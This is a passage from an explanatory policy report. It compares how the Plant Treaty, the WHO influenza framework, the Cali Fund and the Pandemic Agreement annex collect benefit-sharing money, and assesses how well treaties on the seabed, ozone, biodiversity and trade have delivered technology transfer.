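Low revenue is strong evidence against the Protocol as a way to pay for conservation, but much weaker evidence that countries have failed to gain control over their resources. A country may use that control to refuse access, which brings in no money. Malaysia's law, for example, lets officials refuse a permit over concerns about food security, environmental harm or ethical values.

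## Did common funds do better than separate contracts?

A common fund avoids the separate negotiations that made benefit-sharing contracts expensive. Users pay into the fund on standard terms, nobody traces each sample or sequence to its country of origin, and the managers divide the money by a formula.

Governments have created three common funds for genetic resources and are still negotiating a fourth. The influenza fund raises several times as much each year as all the income countries reported from their own contracts. The other two have raised very little from companies.

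| System | Who pays | What triggers payment | Is it compulsory? | What came in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant Treaty fund | Seed companies | Sales of a new variety that others may not freely breed from | Yes, by contract, but easy to avoid | First compulsory payment in 2018, about $119,000; most money came from governments |
| WHO influenza framework | Makers of influenza vaccines, drugs and tests | Use of the WHO's laboratory network | No treaty requires it, but the supply contracts are binding | About $28 million a year, plus promises of vaccine |
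| Cali Fund | Large companies in industries that use DSI | A year's profit or revenue | No | $7,085 by October 2026 |
| Pandemic Agreement annex | Makers of vaccines, drugs and tests | Still under negotiation | Probably by contract with the WHO | Nothing yet |

### Seeds: a compulsory payment that few companies owed

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, or Plant Treaty, took effect in 2004. Its members put seeds and other samples of 64 food and forage crops, including wheat, rice and maize, into a shared system. A breeder who wants a sample signs a standard contract, with no negotiation. Breeders and researchers have received millions of samples this way, so the system has been very good at giving access.

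It has been much worse at collecting money. A company owes the treaty's fund 0.77% of its sales of a new variety if the variety contains material from the system and the company stops others from using the variety for research and breeding, as a patent usually does. On sales of $20 million a year, the company would owe $154,000 a year.

Many companies never reach that point. Breeders in much of the world protect their varieties with plant breeders' rights, which let competitors breed from those varieties, so payment is voluntary. A company can also work from its own older collection or get seeds from a country outside the treaty. The United States, which has one of the world's largest public seed collections, joined only in 2017. Even a company that plans to patent its variety may owe nothing for a decade, because breeding can take that long.

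Under the contract, a company can instead pay 0.5% of sales of all its varieties of a crop, patented or not, for ten years. Money would arrive sooner, but few companies would have a reason to choose this option, because it saves them money only if the varieties that would trigger the 0.77% rate make up more than about 65% of their sales of that crop.

The vegetable seed company Nunhems made the first compulsory payment in 2018. Until then, governments had supplied most of the fund's money. Norway's government, for example, pays 0.1% of the value of the seed sold there, and its seed companies do not have to pay this themselves.

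Governments spent years negotiating a subscription system to close these gaps. A company would pay a small share of its seed sales each year for access to the whole collection, so it would no longer matter which varieties contained material from it. The talks collapsed in Rome in November 2019 over payment rates and sequence data. A breeder who can download a wheat gene doesn't need to order the seed or sign the contract, and many developing countries did not want to add more crops to the system until that gap was closed. Talks resumed in 2022, but a session in Lima in November 2025 also appears to have ended without a deal.

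### Influenza: companies that come back every year

The WHO coordinates a network of laboratories that collect influenza viruses around the world and supply vaccine manufacturers with the viruses they need. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu after it learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesians could not expect to get or afford such vaccines in a pandemic. Other countries needed the samples to track the virus, which gave Indonesia bargaining power.

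The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, after four years of talks. Manufacturers that use the WHO's influenza laboratory network together pay about 28 million dollars a year, half of what the network cost to run in 2010. Their industry associations worked out how to divide this amount among the companies. Manufacturers paid more than 200 million dollars over the first decade.

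The WHO's yearly influenza money is about four and a half times the 6.2 million dollars that countries reported from their own contracts. But a country can largely spend its contract income as it likes, while the WHO spends the influenza money on laboratories, disease surveillance and pandemic preparation, mostly in poorer countries. Indonesia does not receive a royalty when a company uses an Indonesian virus.

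Manufacturers that receive viruses with pandemic potential also sign supply contracts. A vaccine maker chooses two commitments from a list. It can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, reserve at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

No influenza pandemic has yet tested these promises. Even a willing company might be unable to deliver because its own government has banned exports, as happened with some Covid-19 vaccines. The yearly payments are therefore much better evidence of success than the promised doses.

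Companies probably pay because they need the network every year. Legal force does not explain the payments, since the framework is a resolution of the World Health Assembly, not a treaty. Influenza viruses change constantly, so the WHO recommends new vaccine strains twice a year, and its laboratories supply the viruses. A manufacturer that refused to pay would risk a quarrel with the WHO, which its regular business depends on, and with the governments that buy its vaccines. The total that companies pay is also modest and known in advance.

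This advantage may shrink because the framework covers physical viruses, and its members have not settled what a company owes if it makes a vaccine from a downloaded genetic sequence.

### The Cali Fund's terms

Sequence data are hard to fit into either system, because anyone can copy them without signing a contract or belonging to a network. Before the 2024 biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, governments considered charging companies when they access a sequence, use it, earn revenue from it or sell a resulting product. They chose a simpler method based on the size of the whole company.

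The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), a decision that governments adopted on 1 November, sets out the rules. It lists industries that may benefit from digital sequence information (DSI): drugs, food supplements, cosmetics, animal and plant breeding, biotechnology, sequencing equipment, and related information services, including AI. A company in one of these industries should pay if its three-year averages exceed two of three thresholds: 20 million dollars in assets, 50 million in sales and 5 million in profit. The indicative rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. Companies that do not use DSI directly or indirectly are exempt, and governments do not expect public databases or universities to pay.

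A company with a profit margin of 10% would owe the same amount under either rate. A company with revenue of 1 billion dollars and a profit of 50 million would owe 500,000 dollars under the profit rate or 1 million under the revenue rate. The decision does not specify who chooses the rate. If companies do, a biotechnology firm that makes a loss could choose the profit rate and pay nothing, while a very profitable drug company would choose the revenue rate to pay less.

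This method avoids tracing sequences, but a company that used DSI for one minor product would owe as much as an equally large company that used it for all its products.

At least half the money should go to the needs that indigenous peoples and local communities identify for themselves. The rest should support conservation, research and training, mainly in developing countries. Companies that pay the indicative rate receive a certificate for that year, which is supposed to protect them from further claims for money over the same data.

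All of this is voluntary. *Revealed* (Dwyer, 2025), an investigation for the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that many African and Latin American countries wanted a legally binding system. Some negotiating texts used "shall" and "will", but the final decision uses "should". Governments only invited one another to pass laws that would encourage companies to pay. Even "should" was too strong for some in the drug industry. *Multilateral benefit sharing mechanism for digital sequence information*, an article in the trade publication pharmaphorum, argues that "are encouraged to contribute" would have made the voluntary basis clearer.

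### What the Cali Fund received

Officials hoped to announce the first payments into the Cali Fund in spring 2025, soon after it opened, but it was still empty in August. Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* reports that a company gave 1,000 dollars on 19 November, which the British government called a "major milestone".

By October 2026 the Cali Fund had collected 7,085 dollars from three companies, according to an Agence France-Presse report relayed by EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026). The companies were TierraViva AI and Prozomix from Britain and E-BIOM from Belgium. Two other businesses had pledged a combined 3,571 dollars. Ethiopia alone reported that its own contracts had brought in about ten times as much as the fund had collected.

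A company just above the sales and profit thresholds would owe about 50,000 dollars under either rate, so the three payers were either too small to owe anything or paid less than the indicative amount. The fund has apparently received no full payment from a company above the thresholds.

Official expectations were much higher. Dwyer cites a 2024 analysis, requested by the Convention, that put possible income at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The range is wide because the estimate depends on assumptions about who would owe money and how many would pay. A preparatory document cited by AFP used the lower figure. Actual receipts over the first 20 months were about 0.0007% of that annual amount.

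Estimates of what companies would owe also depend on what is counted. Dwyer calculates that, at the indicative rates, AstraZeneca could owe 54 to 88 million dollars a year and GSK 41 to 46 million. But ICF, a consultancy working for the British government, estimated in 2024 that a compulsory 1% levy on large British companies that depend on DSI would raise only about 85 million dollars in total. Dwyer uses the companies' worldwide results, while ICF modelled a levy on British profits, which probably explains most of the gap. A real levy would need to specify which of these it applies to.

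### Why companies held back

Emails that Dwyer obtained show British officials looking for companies to go first. In December 2024 an official asked AstraZeneca whether it might be interested in "demonstrating commitment" as the fund started up. The company replied that it was still assessing its position and declined an invitation to a meeting with other businesses. GSK had nobody available for the meeting and wanted more information about several parts of the scheme.

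Companies' most serious objection is that they could pay the fund and then face a second bill. Suppose a drug company pays $20 million to the Cali Fund, gets its certificate, and then sells a medicine it developed using a sequence from a country whose law covers sequence data. That country might still demand a payment, because the 2024 decision leaves national laws intact and only invites governments to align them with the fund. The risk is real because most countries that earn money from contracts also apply their laws to sequence data.

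Before the Cali conference, the International Chamber of Commerce asked for legal certainty and "a broad licence-to-operate" in its *COP16 business views on a multilateral benefit sharing mechanism*. In August 2026, the drug industry's global federation, IFPMA, was still asking for something similar. In *Seventh meeting of the Subsidiary Body on Implementation (SBI-7)*, it sought assurance that a payment would satisfy national obligations and those under other international agreements. GSK raised the same concern about other agreements. A vaccine maker might eventually deal with the Cali Fund, the influenza framework, the new pandemic rules and a hundred national laws.

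Better certificates might not be enough, because the companies also object to the price. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry called the rates unrealistic. GSK told officials that revenue-based payments would be disproportionate and could hold back new medicines. It suggested that organisations using the databases pay subscriptions based on their size, which would spread the cost over more users. Guilherme Cintra of IFPMA argues that the fund rests on wrong assumptions about how companies use sequence data to discover drugs.

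ICF compared a levy, a flat fee and a subscription. It expected all of them to do some harm to innovation, but found that a levy on profits would do the least harm to innovation and competition. That counts against the claim that the 1% rate is uniquely damaging, though ICF studied a compulsory levy on every large British user.

The British drug association's position is also hard to satisfy. Just before the Cali conference, it asked the government to delay the details or support a voluntary fund that Japan and South Korea had proposed. Governments made the fund voluntary, but in March 2025 the association wrote that it was unlikely to attract significant contributors. The association also urged Britain to discourage countries from putting the decision into national law, because it feared that conflicting national rules would weaken the incentive to pay. But the certificates will protect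 companies only if national authorities recognise them, and in many countries recognition will probably require new laws.

Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told AFP that companies may also not want to pay while their competitors don't. Siva Thambisetty of the London School of Economics thinks industry associations cause much of the hesitation because they don't want the first payment to set an expensive precedent. She expects a company that goes first to earn goodwill from investors, but so far that prospect has not persuaded any large company to pay.

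### Would provider countries give up too much?

Provider countries and campaigners, by contrast, worry that payment into the fund would replace national claims, as industry wants. A country that agreed to this would give up a legal right in return for a share of whatever companies choose to give. India, for example, would be foolish to trade a national system that has raised tens of millions of dollars for a share of the fund's 7,085 dollars.

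The CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, fears that the system could also weaken control over the data. In a speech published as Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), it warned against a new route for taking and selling genetic resources from poorer countries without consent or fair benefits. It wants those countries and indigenous peoples to have a say in how scientists produce sequence data and who may use it.

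The fund has not taken away any country's legal rights, because the 2024 decision protects existing laws and treaties. The danger is that governments might make concessions later to get companies to pay. Companies want countries to limit their claims first, but countries want to receive the money before they do.

A binding system could end this deadlock, but it would need national laws. Pakhi Das of Plant-for-the-Planet, an environmental group, told AFP that no country has a law encouraging payments to the Cali Fund or is considering one. Britain and Chile launched a group called "friends of the Cali Fund", and Norway, Germany, the Netherlands and Colombia have joined. The members promote the fund but have not required their companies to pay.

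### What governments decided in Yerevan

The next conference, COP17, met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Governments had promised two years earlier to set the thresholds and rates there, but they arrived still divided over how the fund should work. Before ministers met on 28 October, the COP17 president asked in a letter, *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, whether the system should start immediately, with a review in two years, or wait for better rules.

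Much of the disagreement was over whether companies could pay only on revenue from products that use DSI. A company with 50 billion dollars in revenue, of which 2 billion came from such products, would owe 50 million dollars if the existing rate applied to all its revenue, but only 2 million if it applied to those products alone. The change might attract companies that now pay nothing, but it could also reduce payments from companies that might otherwise have paid on all their revenue.

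It would also bring back the tracing that the fund was supposed to avoid. Several governments and organisations raised this objection in comments summarised in the Convention on Biological Diversity secretariat's June 2026 paper, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. Somebody would have to decide whether a vaccine "used" a sequence that a scientist looked at and rejected. The company would know most about this but would have a reason to say no.

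*Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the president's draft decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, postpones most of these questions. It reaffirms the 1% and 0.1% rates as indicative and sends a study of them to a later meeting. It creates a working group to develop the system before the next conference and commissions another study of product-based payments. It also asks for views on what "direct and indirect use" of DSI means. Companies that make no such use are exempt, so governments had opened the fund without agreeing exactly who should pay.

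The draft lets the fund's steering committee issue certificates on an interim basis while governments work out what legal effect the certificates should have. Only companies that pay at the indicative rates would qualify, and a national authority might not accept their certificates.

The fund could also start paying out before governments agree on a permanent formula, but only if it reaches 150 million dollars. If AstraZeneca and GSK both paid what Dwyer estimates, it would get there in their second year. The draft's interim formula would divide the first 150 million as follows, before operating costs:

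| Recipients | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developing countries and economies in transition | 45% | $67.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | 5% | $7.5 million |
| Developing and transition countries, by an index of their biodiversity | 35% | $52.5 million |
| The same countries, in equal parts | 10% | $15 million |
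| The same countries, with more for those with lower incomes | 5% | $7.5 million |

Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts at the conference. The adopted wording may differ from the president's draft. The next conference, in Quito in 2028, will review the fund and could change the terms.

The formula will probably become more contentious if money arrives. *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, a 2026 study published by the London School of Economics, finds that the three criteria governments listed in Cali favor different countries. The criteria are biodiversity, the geographical origin of the sequences and a country's need for training and equipment. A poor country with a vast rainforest but no sequencing laboratory might score very well on biodiversity and need but badly on origin, because few scientists have sequenced its species.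 The draft's interim formula leaves out origin, which avoids penalizing such a country but also means that a country's payment would not depend on what companies took from it.

### The unfinished rules for pathogens

The WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its most contentious part, the sharing of pathogens and benefits, to an annex. They aim to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May* (2026). Under the annex, countries would quickly share pathogens with pandemic potential and their genetic sequences, and would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests.

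The agreement already contains a target for pandemics. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to the WHO as they produce it, at least half as a donation and the rest for sale at affordable prices. As with influenza, they would commit to this in contracts with the WHO. The annex has to specify when countries must share and what companies owe in return.

Ramakrishnan (2026) describes the September 2026 round of talks in *WHO*, written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally supports developing countries' demands. Many developed countries want a country to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen, and then to share samples and sequences on request. The European Union is reportedly worried that a country might not report a discovery because it sees no immediate risk. Other countries want to assess the risk first, since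 a virus found in a remote animal population may not be infecting anybody.

Developing countries are also unwilling to promise samples without knowing what they will get in return. One delegate told Third World Network that developed countries wanted access to pathogens that cause smaller emergencies, but would commit to sharing health products only in a full pandemic. Under such a deal, a country with a deadly regional outbreak would have to send the virus abroad but would have no claim to the vaccine. Developed countries can reasonably reply that fast sharing helps everyone, including the country with the outbreak, and that bargaining could cost lives.

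The same dispute now includes how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. Most developed countries prefer an open definition, "including" listed pathogens and new ones that meet certain criteria. Many developing countries prefer "comprised of", which would fix the limits of what they must share.

There is some agreement on the process. After a country detects a pathogen, it would assess the risk, tell the WHO and provide material and sequences through authorised organisations. Each sample and sequence would carry a permanent identifier. Biodiversity negotiators rejected similar tracing as impractical, but it is easier for pathogens because when a company sells a vaccine against a new virus, it is obvious which virus it used.

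### What made companies pay

Making payment compulsory was not enough to ensure that companies paid. The Plant Treaty's contract is legally binding, but breeders could avoid owing anything by choosing certain seeds or forms of protection. Under the influenza framework, manufacturers pay without a treaty obligation because they want next year's viruses, and the people who ask for the money also run the service that supplies them. By contrast, a company that ignores the Cali Fund can still download the same sequences.

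The influenza fund's smaller bill probably helped as well. All the influenza manufacturers together pay about 28 million dollars a year, and AstraZeneca alone could owe the Cali Fund two to three times that. A relatively small group of manufacturers could divide a fixed bill among themselves, while the Cali Fund has to persuade companies in many industries to accept a charge that grows with their business. There are too few cases to separate the effect of a smaller bill from the effect of offering a service companies need.

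Lack of time explains the Cali Fund's poor results less well than it explains the Plant Treaty's. Under the treaty, seed companies had to breed a new variety before they owed anything. The Cali Fund asks for a share of profits that companies already earn, so they could have paid in its first year. However, Landry told AFP that early receipts alone cannot show whether the fund will succeed, and one payment from a large company could still greatly increase them.

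Governments could try to give the fund the kind of leverage the influenza network has by restricting access to the sequence databases. That would hurt scientists in poorer countries who rely on free data, and it would conflict with the open access that governments endorsed in Cali. It may also be impractical. Most of those who commented on a proposed database under the Convention opposed it or had strong reservations, citing its cost and complexity.

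A levy in the countries where the companies operate would leave the databases open. If ICF's estimate is right, a British levy alone would raise more in one year than the Nagoya Protocol's members have together reported receiving since 2014. Companies could not avoid payment by finding another source of sequences, though they might move profits abroad or dispute that they use DSI. The main obstacle is that Britain would be charging its own companies to benefit other countries, which no government has yet agreed to do.

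## What became of treaty promises to transfer technology?

Poorer countries have asked for technology as well as money, because a country that can make its own vaccines depends less on what others choose to give. Between 1982 and 1994, governments promised technology transfer in treaties on the seabed, the ozone layer, biodiversity and trade. Transfer means passing on equipment, know-how or rights so that recipients can use and adapt the technology themselves. Only the ozone treaty clearly achieved this on a large scale.

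### What a licence leaves out

In October 2020 the American drug company Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic. That removed a legal risk for other manufacturers, but Moderna did not show them how to make the vaccine. Afrigen, a South African company backed by the WHO, had to work largely from published information. It produced a laboratory-scale version in early 2022, after Moderna had shipped about 800 million doses in 2021. Afrigen still had to learn how to make the vaccine in large quantities.

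A manufacturer that receives a technology needs the right machines and materials. It also needs tacit know-how, which people gain by doing a job and find hard to write down, such as noticing early that a batch is going wrong. Experienced staff usually pass this on in person, so the manufacturer needs trained people who can learn it. It also needs the right to adapt the technology. A licence may let a company make a product but forbid it to change the design or export the result.

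In biodiversity work, skills often matter more than machines. Ntona (2017), in *Technology transfer*, notes that most of the newer technologies in this field consist mainly of knowledge held by trained people. A gene sequencer, like shared computing power, is of little use without people trained to use it.

The four treaties differ in who has to act and who pays:

| Treaty | Who must do what | Who pays | Result |
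|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | Seabed miners must supply their technology on request | The recipient, on commercial terms | Governments removed the duty in 1994, before commercial mining began |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone, as amended in 1990 | Governments must take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes | Rich countries, through a dedicated fund | Developing countries almost entirely stopped using CFCs by 2010 |
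| Biodiversity Convention, 1992, and Nagoya Protocol, 2010 | Governments must "provide and/or facilitate" access, and later "promote and encourage" it | The Convention's funding system, "where necessary" | Some good projects, but no measure of the technology received |
| TRIPS agreement, 1994 | Rich countries must give their companies and institutions incentives | Rich countries, with no set amount | Hundreds of listed programmes, with little sign that the treaty caused them |

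### Biodiversity: technology on terms the owner accepts

Article 16 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, *Access to and Transfer of Technology*, covers technology that helps conserve biodiversity or makes use of genetic resources. Developing countries should get this technology on "fair and most favourable terms", but concessional terms, such as a reduced price, apply only "where mutually agreed". If the technology is patented, the terms must also be consistent with "adequate and effective protection" of the patent.

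Suppose a German company patents a way to make an enzyme from a Malawian microbe, and a laboratory in Malawi wants to use the method. Germany must take measures, "as appropriate", aimed at giving Malawi access on mutually agreed terms. The company can still refuse or ask for more than Malawi can afford, and Germany could argue that any suitable policy fulfils its duty.

However, another paragraph of Article 16 requires governments to cooperate so that patents support the Convention's aims, though this cooperation is also subject to national and international law. Despite these qualifications, President George H. W. Bush refused to sign the Convention in 1992, partly because his administration thought it threatened American patents.

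Ntona points out that biotechnology, unlike most conservation technology, is often patented, which may limit governments' influence over its owners. The duty to transfer technology is therefore weakest for the technologies most likely to make money.

Article 23 of the Nagoya Protocol did little to strengthen the promise to transfer technology. In the text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, parties "undertake to promote and encourage" transfer to developing countries. They must also cooperate in research and, "where possible and appropriate", do so in the country that supplied the genetic resources.

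In the 2026 review of the Protocol, the CBD Secretariat counted 66 members (47%) that had cooperated in research and development, compared with 44% in 2018. The true share is probably higher, because many members had not yet submitted the report that covers cooperation. The figure is also a poor measure of technology transfer, because it includes other kinds of cooperation. Finland, for example, reported a project in which Nordic experts wrote joint guidance on managing genetic resources.

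PharmaMar, a Spanish company that looks for medicines in sea creatures, trained divers and taxonomists in Comoros, supplied laboratory equipment and paid for doctoral studies. Malawi obtained training for its scientists, DNA sequencing equipment, facilities for freezing biological samples and a mobile laboratory through partnerships with British research institutions. Bhutan upgraded a laboratory with help from several partners and launched nine products in 2025.

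Some of this came through ordinary aid and research projects, so it is hard to know how much to credit to the Protocol. In some countries, though, access rules clearly played a part. Cameroon wrote cooperation into its contracts, and its institutions learned to extract and sequence DNA. Malaysia's law requires foreign researchers to work with local institutions. These governments made technology or training a condition of access, which gave them more influence over users than Article 23 does.

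Governments also reported why transfers failed. Some laboratories were too poorly equipped to use advanced technology. Projects were short and depended on donors, and trained staff left.

### TRIPS: incentives that nobody can measure

TRIPS requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect patents. Many poorer countries saw technology transfer as part of what they would get in return. The promise in Article 66.2 covers the least developed countries, which the United Nations identifies by their low income, poor health and education, and vulnerable economies.

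Article 66.2 of the TRIPS Agreement says that developed countries "shall provide incentives to enterprises and institutions" to encourage technology transfer to least-developed countries. The word "shall" makes this a legal duty, but Watal and Caminero (2018) point out in *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement* that the duty is to offer incentives, not to ensure that any technology is transferred. The agreement does not define "incentives", "technology transfer" or "developed country". A government could plausibly claim to have complied by offering a tax break that no company used.

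In *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?* (2008), Suerie Moon examined whether Article 66.2 had led rich countries to do more than they would have done anyway. Moon reviewed all 56 reports, totalling 830 pages, that 21 countries and the European Communities had submitted between 1999 and 2007. For each programme reported, Moon recorded which countries it targeted, whether it was technical, and whether it passed on skills, knowledge or equipment.

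The reports listed 292 programmes. Only 90 specifically targeted least developed countries that belonged to the WTO, and 64 of those, or 22% of the total, involved technology transfer, even under Moon's generous definition, which included scholarships in technical fields and support for primary schools. Spain listed a patent database for Latin America, where the WTO had no least developed members. Australia included about 300 million dollars of aid for better governance. Ireland said it was not involved in technology transfer, but argued that its aid for basic needs helped countries benefit from programmes run by others.

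The 22% may understate the help that reached the poorest countries, because Moon did not count programmes for whole regions or for all developing countries. The European Union has said that it cannot easily separate out the part of such programmes that goes to the least developed countries. But the figure does not measure how well the 64 programmes worked, and governments had a strong incentive to list anything that might count.

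The larger problem was the lack of a baseline. Only Sweden said that Article 66.2 had directly led to one of its programmes, so the others could have been relabelled aid. The reports also gave funding figures for only about half of all programmes. Moon (2011) re-examined the reports in *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* and still found little evidence of significant extra incentives.

Reporting has improved since then. Watal and Caminero, who work for the WTO, counted 104 of the 126 main reports they expected between 2003 and 2016. Many followed a clearer format that the least developed countries had proposed. The programmes reported still included help with elections in Zambia and monitoring of working conditions in Cambodian factories. No recipient had told the WTO of any on-the-ground assessment of whether the incentives had worked. Many recipients' delegations in Geneva have too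 few people to study the reports.

The WTO (2023) reports that nine members listed more than 754 programmes between 2018 and 2020. That is over two and a half times as many as Moon found in nine years, but countries may simply have become better at listing them. *Reflection on the implementation of Decision on Implementation of Article 66.2* (van Weelde, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sorts 708 programmes from the same period into seven fields, including business, trade and finance, where a programme may involve no technology at all.

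The LDC Group (2018), which represents the recipient countries, told the WTO that rich countries were not meeting the letter or the spirit of the article, and that it was unclear whether their incentives led to enough technology transfer. By 2008 no country had brought a formal case, and the article's wording is so vague that a complainant could easily lose.

More recently, the poorer countries have asked for a list of suggested incentives, including tax exemptions for companies that transfer technology and extra points in government tenders for bidders with a transfer plan. The South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) supports the idea and reports that WTO members failed to reach a decision on it in December 2025. They discussed it again in April 2026, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *TRIPS Council considers technology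 transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints*. The list would be voluntary, although the promise it is meant to help fulfil, made three decades ago, is binding.

Least developed countries have had to give up less than the bargain suggests, however, because the WTO has repeatedly extended their exemption from most of the agreement's duties.

### The seabed: a strict duty that nobody had to perform

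Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered in lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention treated these minerals as the common heritage of mankind. It provided for an international mining company, the Enterprise, to work alongside private and state miners. The Enterprise would start with no technology, so the Convention required the other miners to supply it.

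Under Annex III, a miner had to make its technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy an equivalent on the open market. A miner could use an outside supplier's technology on the seabed only if the supplier promised in writing to make it available to the Enterprise too. Developing countries that wanted to mine certain reserved areas could benefit from the same rules.

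The drafters understood what transfer requires and defined technology to include equipment, manuals, designs, training, technical advice and the legal right to use all of these. The biodiversity treaties and TRIPS contain no definition this precise.

The Reagan administration refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and compulsory technology transfer was one of its main objections. Most other industrialised countries did not ratify it either. By the early 1990s, metal prices were low and seabed mining looked distant, but the Convention was about to take effect, and hardly any of the countries that had the technology or could pay for the new institutions had joined.

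Governments therefore rewrote the mining rules in July 1994. Under the new text, in ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's *Section 5. Transfer of Technology*, the Enterprise and developing countries are to look for technology "on the open market, or through joint-venture arrangements". If they cannot get it, the international seabed authority "may request" miners and their governments to help. The original duty no longer applies. Germany, Japan, France and Britain then joined, but the United States has stayed out.

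Commercial mining had not begun, so we cannot learn from the seabed rules whether compulsory transfer would have worked. They do show that a strict rule achieves little if the countries whose companies must obey it can refuse to join the treaty.

### Ozone: paying the extra cost

Manufacturers once used chemicals called CFCs in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to cut them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, but China and India stayed out. Both countries used few CFCs per person and wanted many more refrigerators. They did not see why they should pay more for those refrigerators to solve a problem that rich countries had caused.

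Governments created the Multilateral Fund at a meeting in London in 1990. Its first three-year budget was 160 million dollars, with up to 80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the banned chemicals. For example, a refrigerator factory that uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year might need $1.2 million of new equipment and $100,000 of training. If the new process also costs $200,000 more to run at first but saves $50,000 on materials, the incremental cost is $1.45 million.

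The fund also capped what it would pay per kilogram of chemicals a project eliminated. For household refrigerators in the 1990s the cap was $13.76, so this factory could get at most $1.376 million and would have to cover the other $74,000 itself. (The factory's costs are invented.) The fund would not pay for a bigger factory or for improvements unrelated to ozone, and it reduced the grant if a company from a rich country owned part of the business.

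The word "agreed" mattered because donors and recipients had negotiated a list of costs that the fund could cover, including patents, royalties, equipment, training and research to adapt a technology to local conditions. A committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries approved the projects, so neither side could decide alone which costs qualified.

By the end of 2019, about 45 countries had paid more than 4 billion dollars into the fund. Governments agreed on a further budget of 965 million for 2024 to 2026. The fund did not spend all of this money on technology. In 1999, for example, it agreed to pay China 150 million dollars and India 82 million to close down their CFC production.

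Developing countries ended nearly all production and use of CFCs by 2010, apart from small exemptions such as asthma inhalers. The fund was only partly responsible, because substitutes also became cheaper and the Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. Some factories cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had risen again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery.

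Donors had good reason to pay because CFCs from a factory in India also expose people in Australia and the United States to more radiation. The economist Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) cites American government estimates from the 1980s that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion if it alone cut CFCs and $3.6 trillion if other countries did so too, mostly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. These estimates depend heavily on the value placed on a life, but even a hundredth of the extra $2.2 trillion would be more than five times what all donors had paid by 2019. Chemical companies in rich countries also had substitutes to sell.

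The fund was less successful at helping countries make the substitutes themselves. An Indian company, SRF, wanted to produce HFC-134a, a refrigerant that replaced CFCs. A foreign supplier reportedly asked for 25 million dollars for the technology, several times what Indian producers thought fair. Alternatively, it would accept a majority stake in a joint venture or limits on SRF's exports. SRF eventually developed its own process. A refrigerator maker could buy new machines from competing suppliers, but only a few companies knew how to make the new refrigerant, and they did not want another competitor.

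### When did technology move?

The ozone fund had several advantages, and it is impossible to tell from one success which mattered most. Donors probably paid out of self-interest, since a rich country that failed to help China give up CFCs would have had more skin cancer at home. The Biodiversity Convention also says that what developing countries can do will depend on finance and technology from richer ones, but a rich country suffers no obvious harm if it fails to help Malawi build a laboratory.

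The fund also had a clear task, because its managers could count the tonnes of CFCs that a factory stopped using and pay accordingly. The goal in TRIPS is a "sound and viable technological base", but there is no agreed way to tell whether a country has one.

It also helped that the recipients were often working factories. Their engineers already made refrigerators or foam and had to learn a different method, which is much easier than starting an industry. Many of the least developed countries that TRIPS is supposed to help have few such factories.

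The owners of the technology also benefited from sharing it. PharmaMar had a reason to train divers in Comoros because it wanted to study marine animals there, and equipment makers were happy to sell machines that the ozone fund paid for. The seabed rules also promised payment, but they required miners to transfer technology to a future competitor. SRF's experience suggests that owners resist supplying future competitors even when a fund is ready to cover reasonable costs.

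### Do trade and investment do more?

Many economists would say that treaty duties transfer far less technology than companies do when they sell machines, build factories abroad and train the people who work there. On this view, a poor country should improve its schools, attract investors and protect their patents.

There is good evidence that stronger patent laws can increase technology transfer within multinational companies. *Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer?* (Lee Branstetter, Raymond Fisman and C. Fritz Foley, 2006) examined what American multinationals' subsidiaries in 16 countries paid their parent companies for technology before and after those countries strengthened their patent laws between 1982 and 1999. Among companies that had relied heavily on patents, these payments rose by more than 30%. Higher payments could just mean higher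 prices, but the subsidiaries also spent more on research, which suggests that they were receiving and adapting more technology.

None of the 16 countries was among the least developed. They included China, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, which offered large markets or skilled workers. Watal and Caminero note that countries with large markets can attract technology, or even force companies to hand it over, whether or not a treaty requires it. Moon expects the market to bring very little technology to the poorest countries without extra incentives. The technology in the 2006 study went to the multinationals' own subsidiaries, and local companies may have learned much less.

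The study does not compare investment with treaty programmes, so it cannot show that treaties are useless. The ozone fund also relied on trade, because it covered the extra cost and factories then bought much of their new equipment from commercial suppliers.

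## What does research on foreign aid say about distributing large sums?

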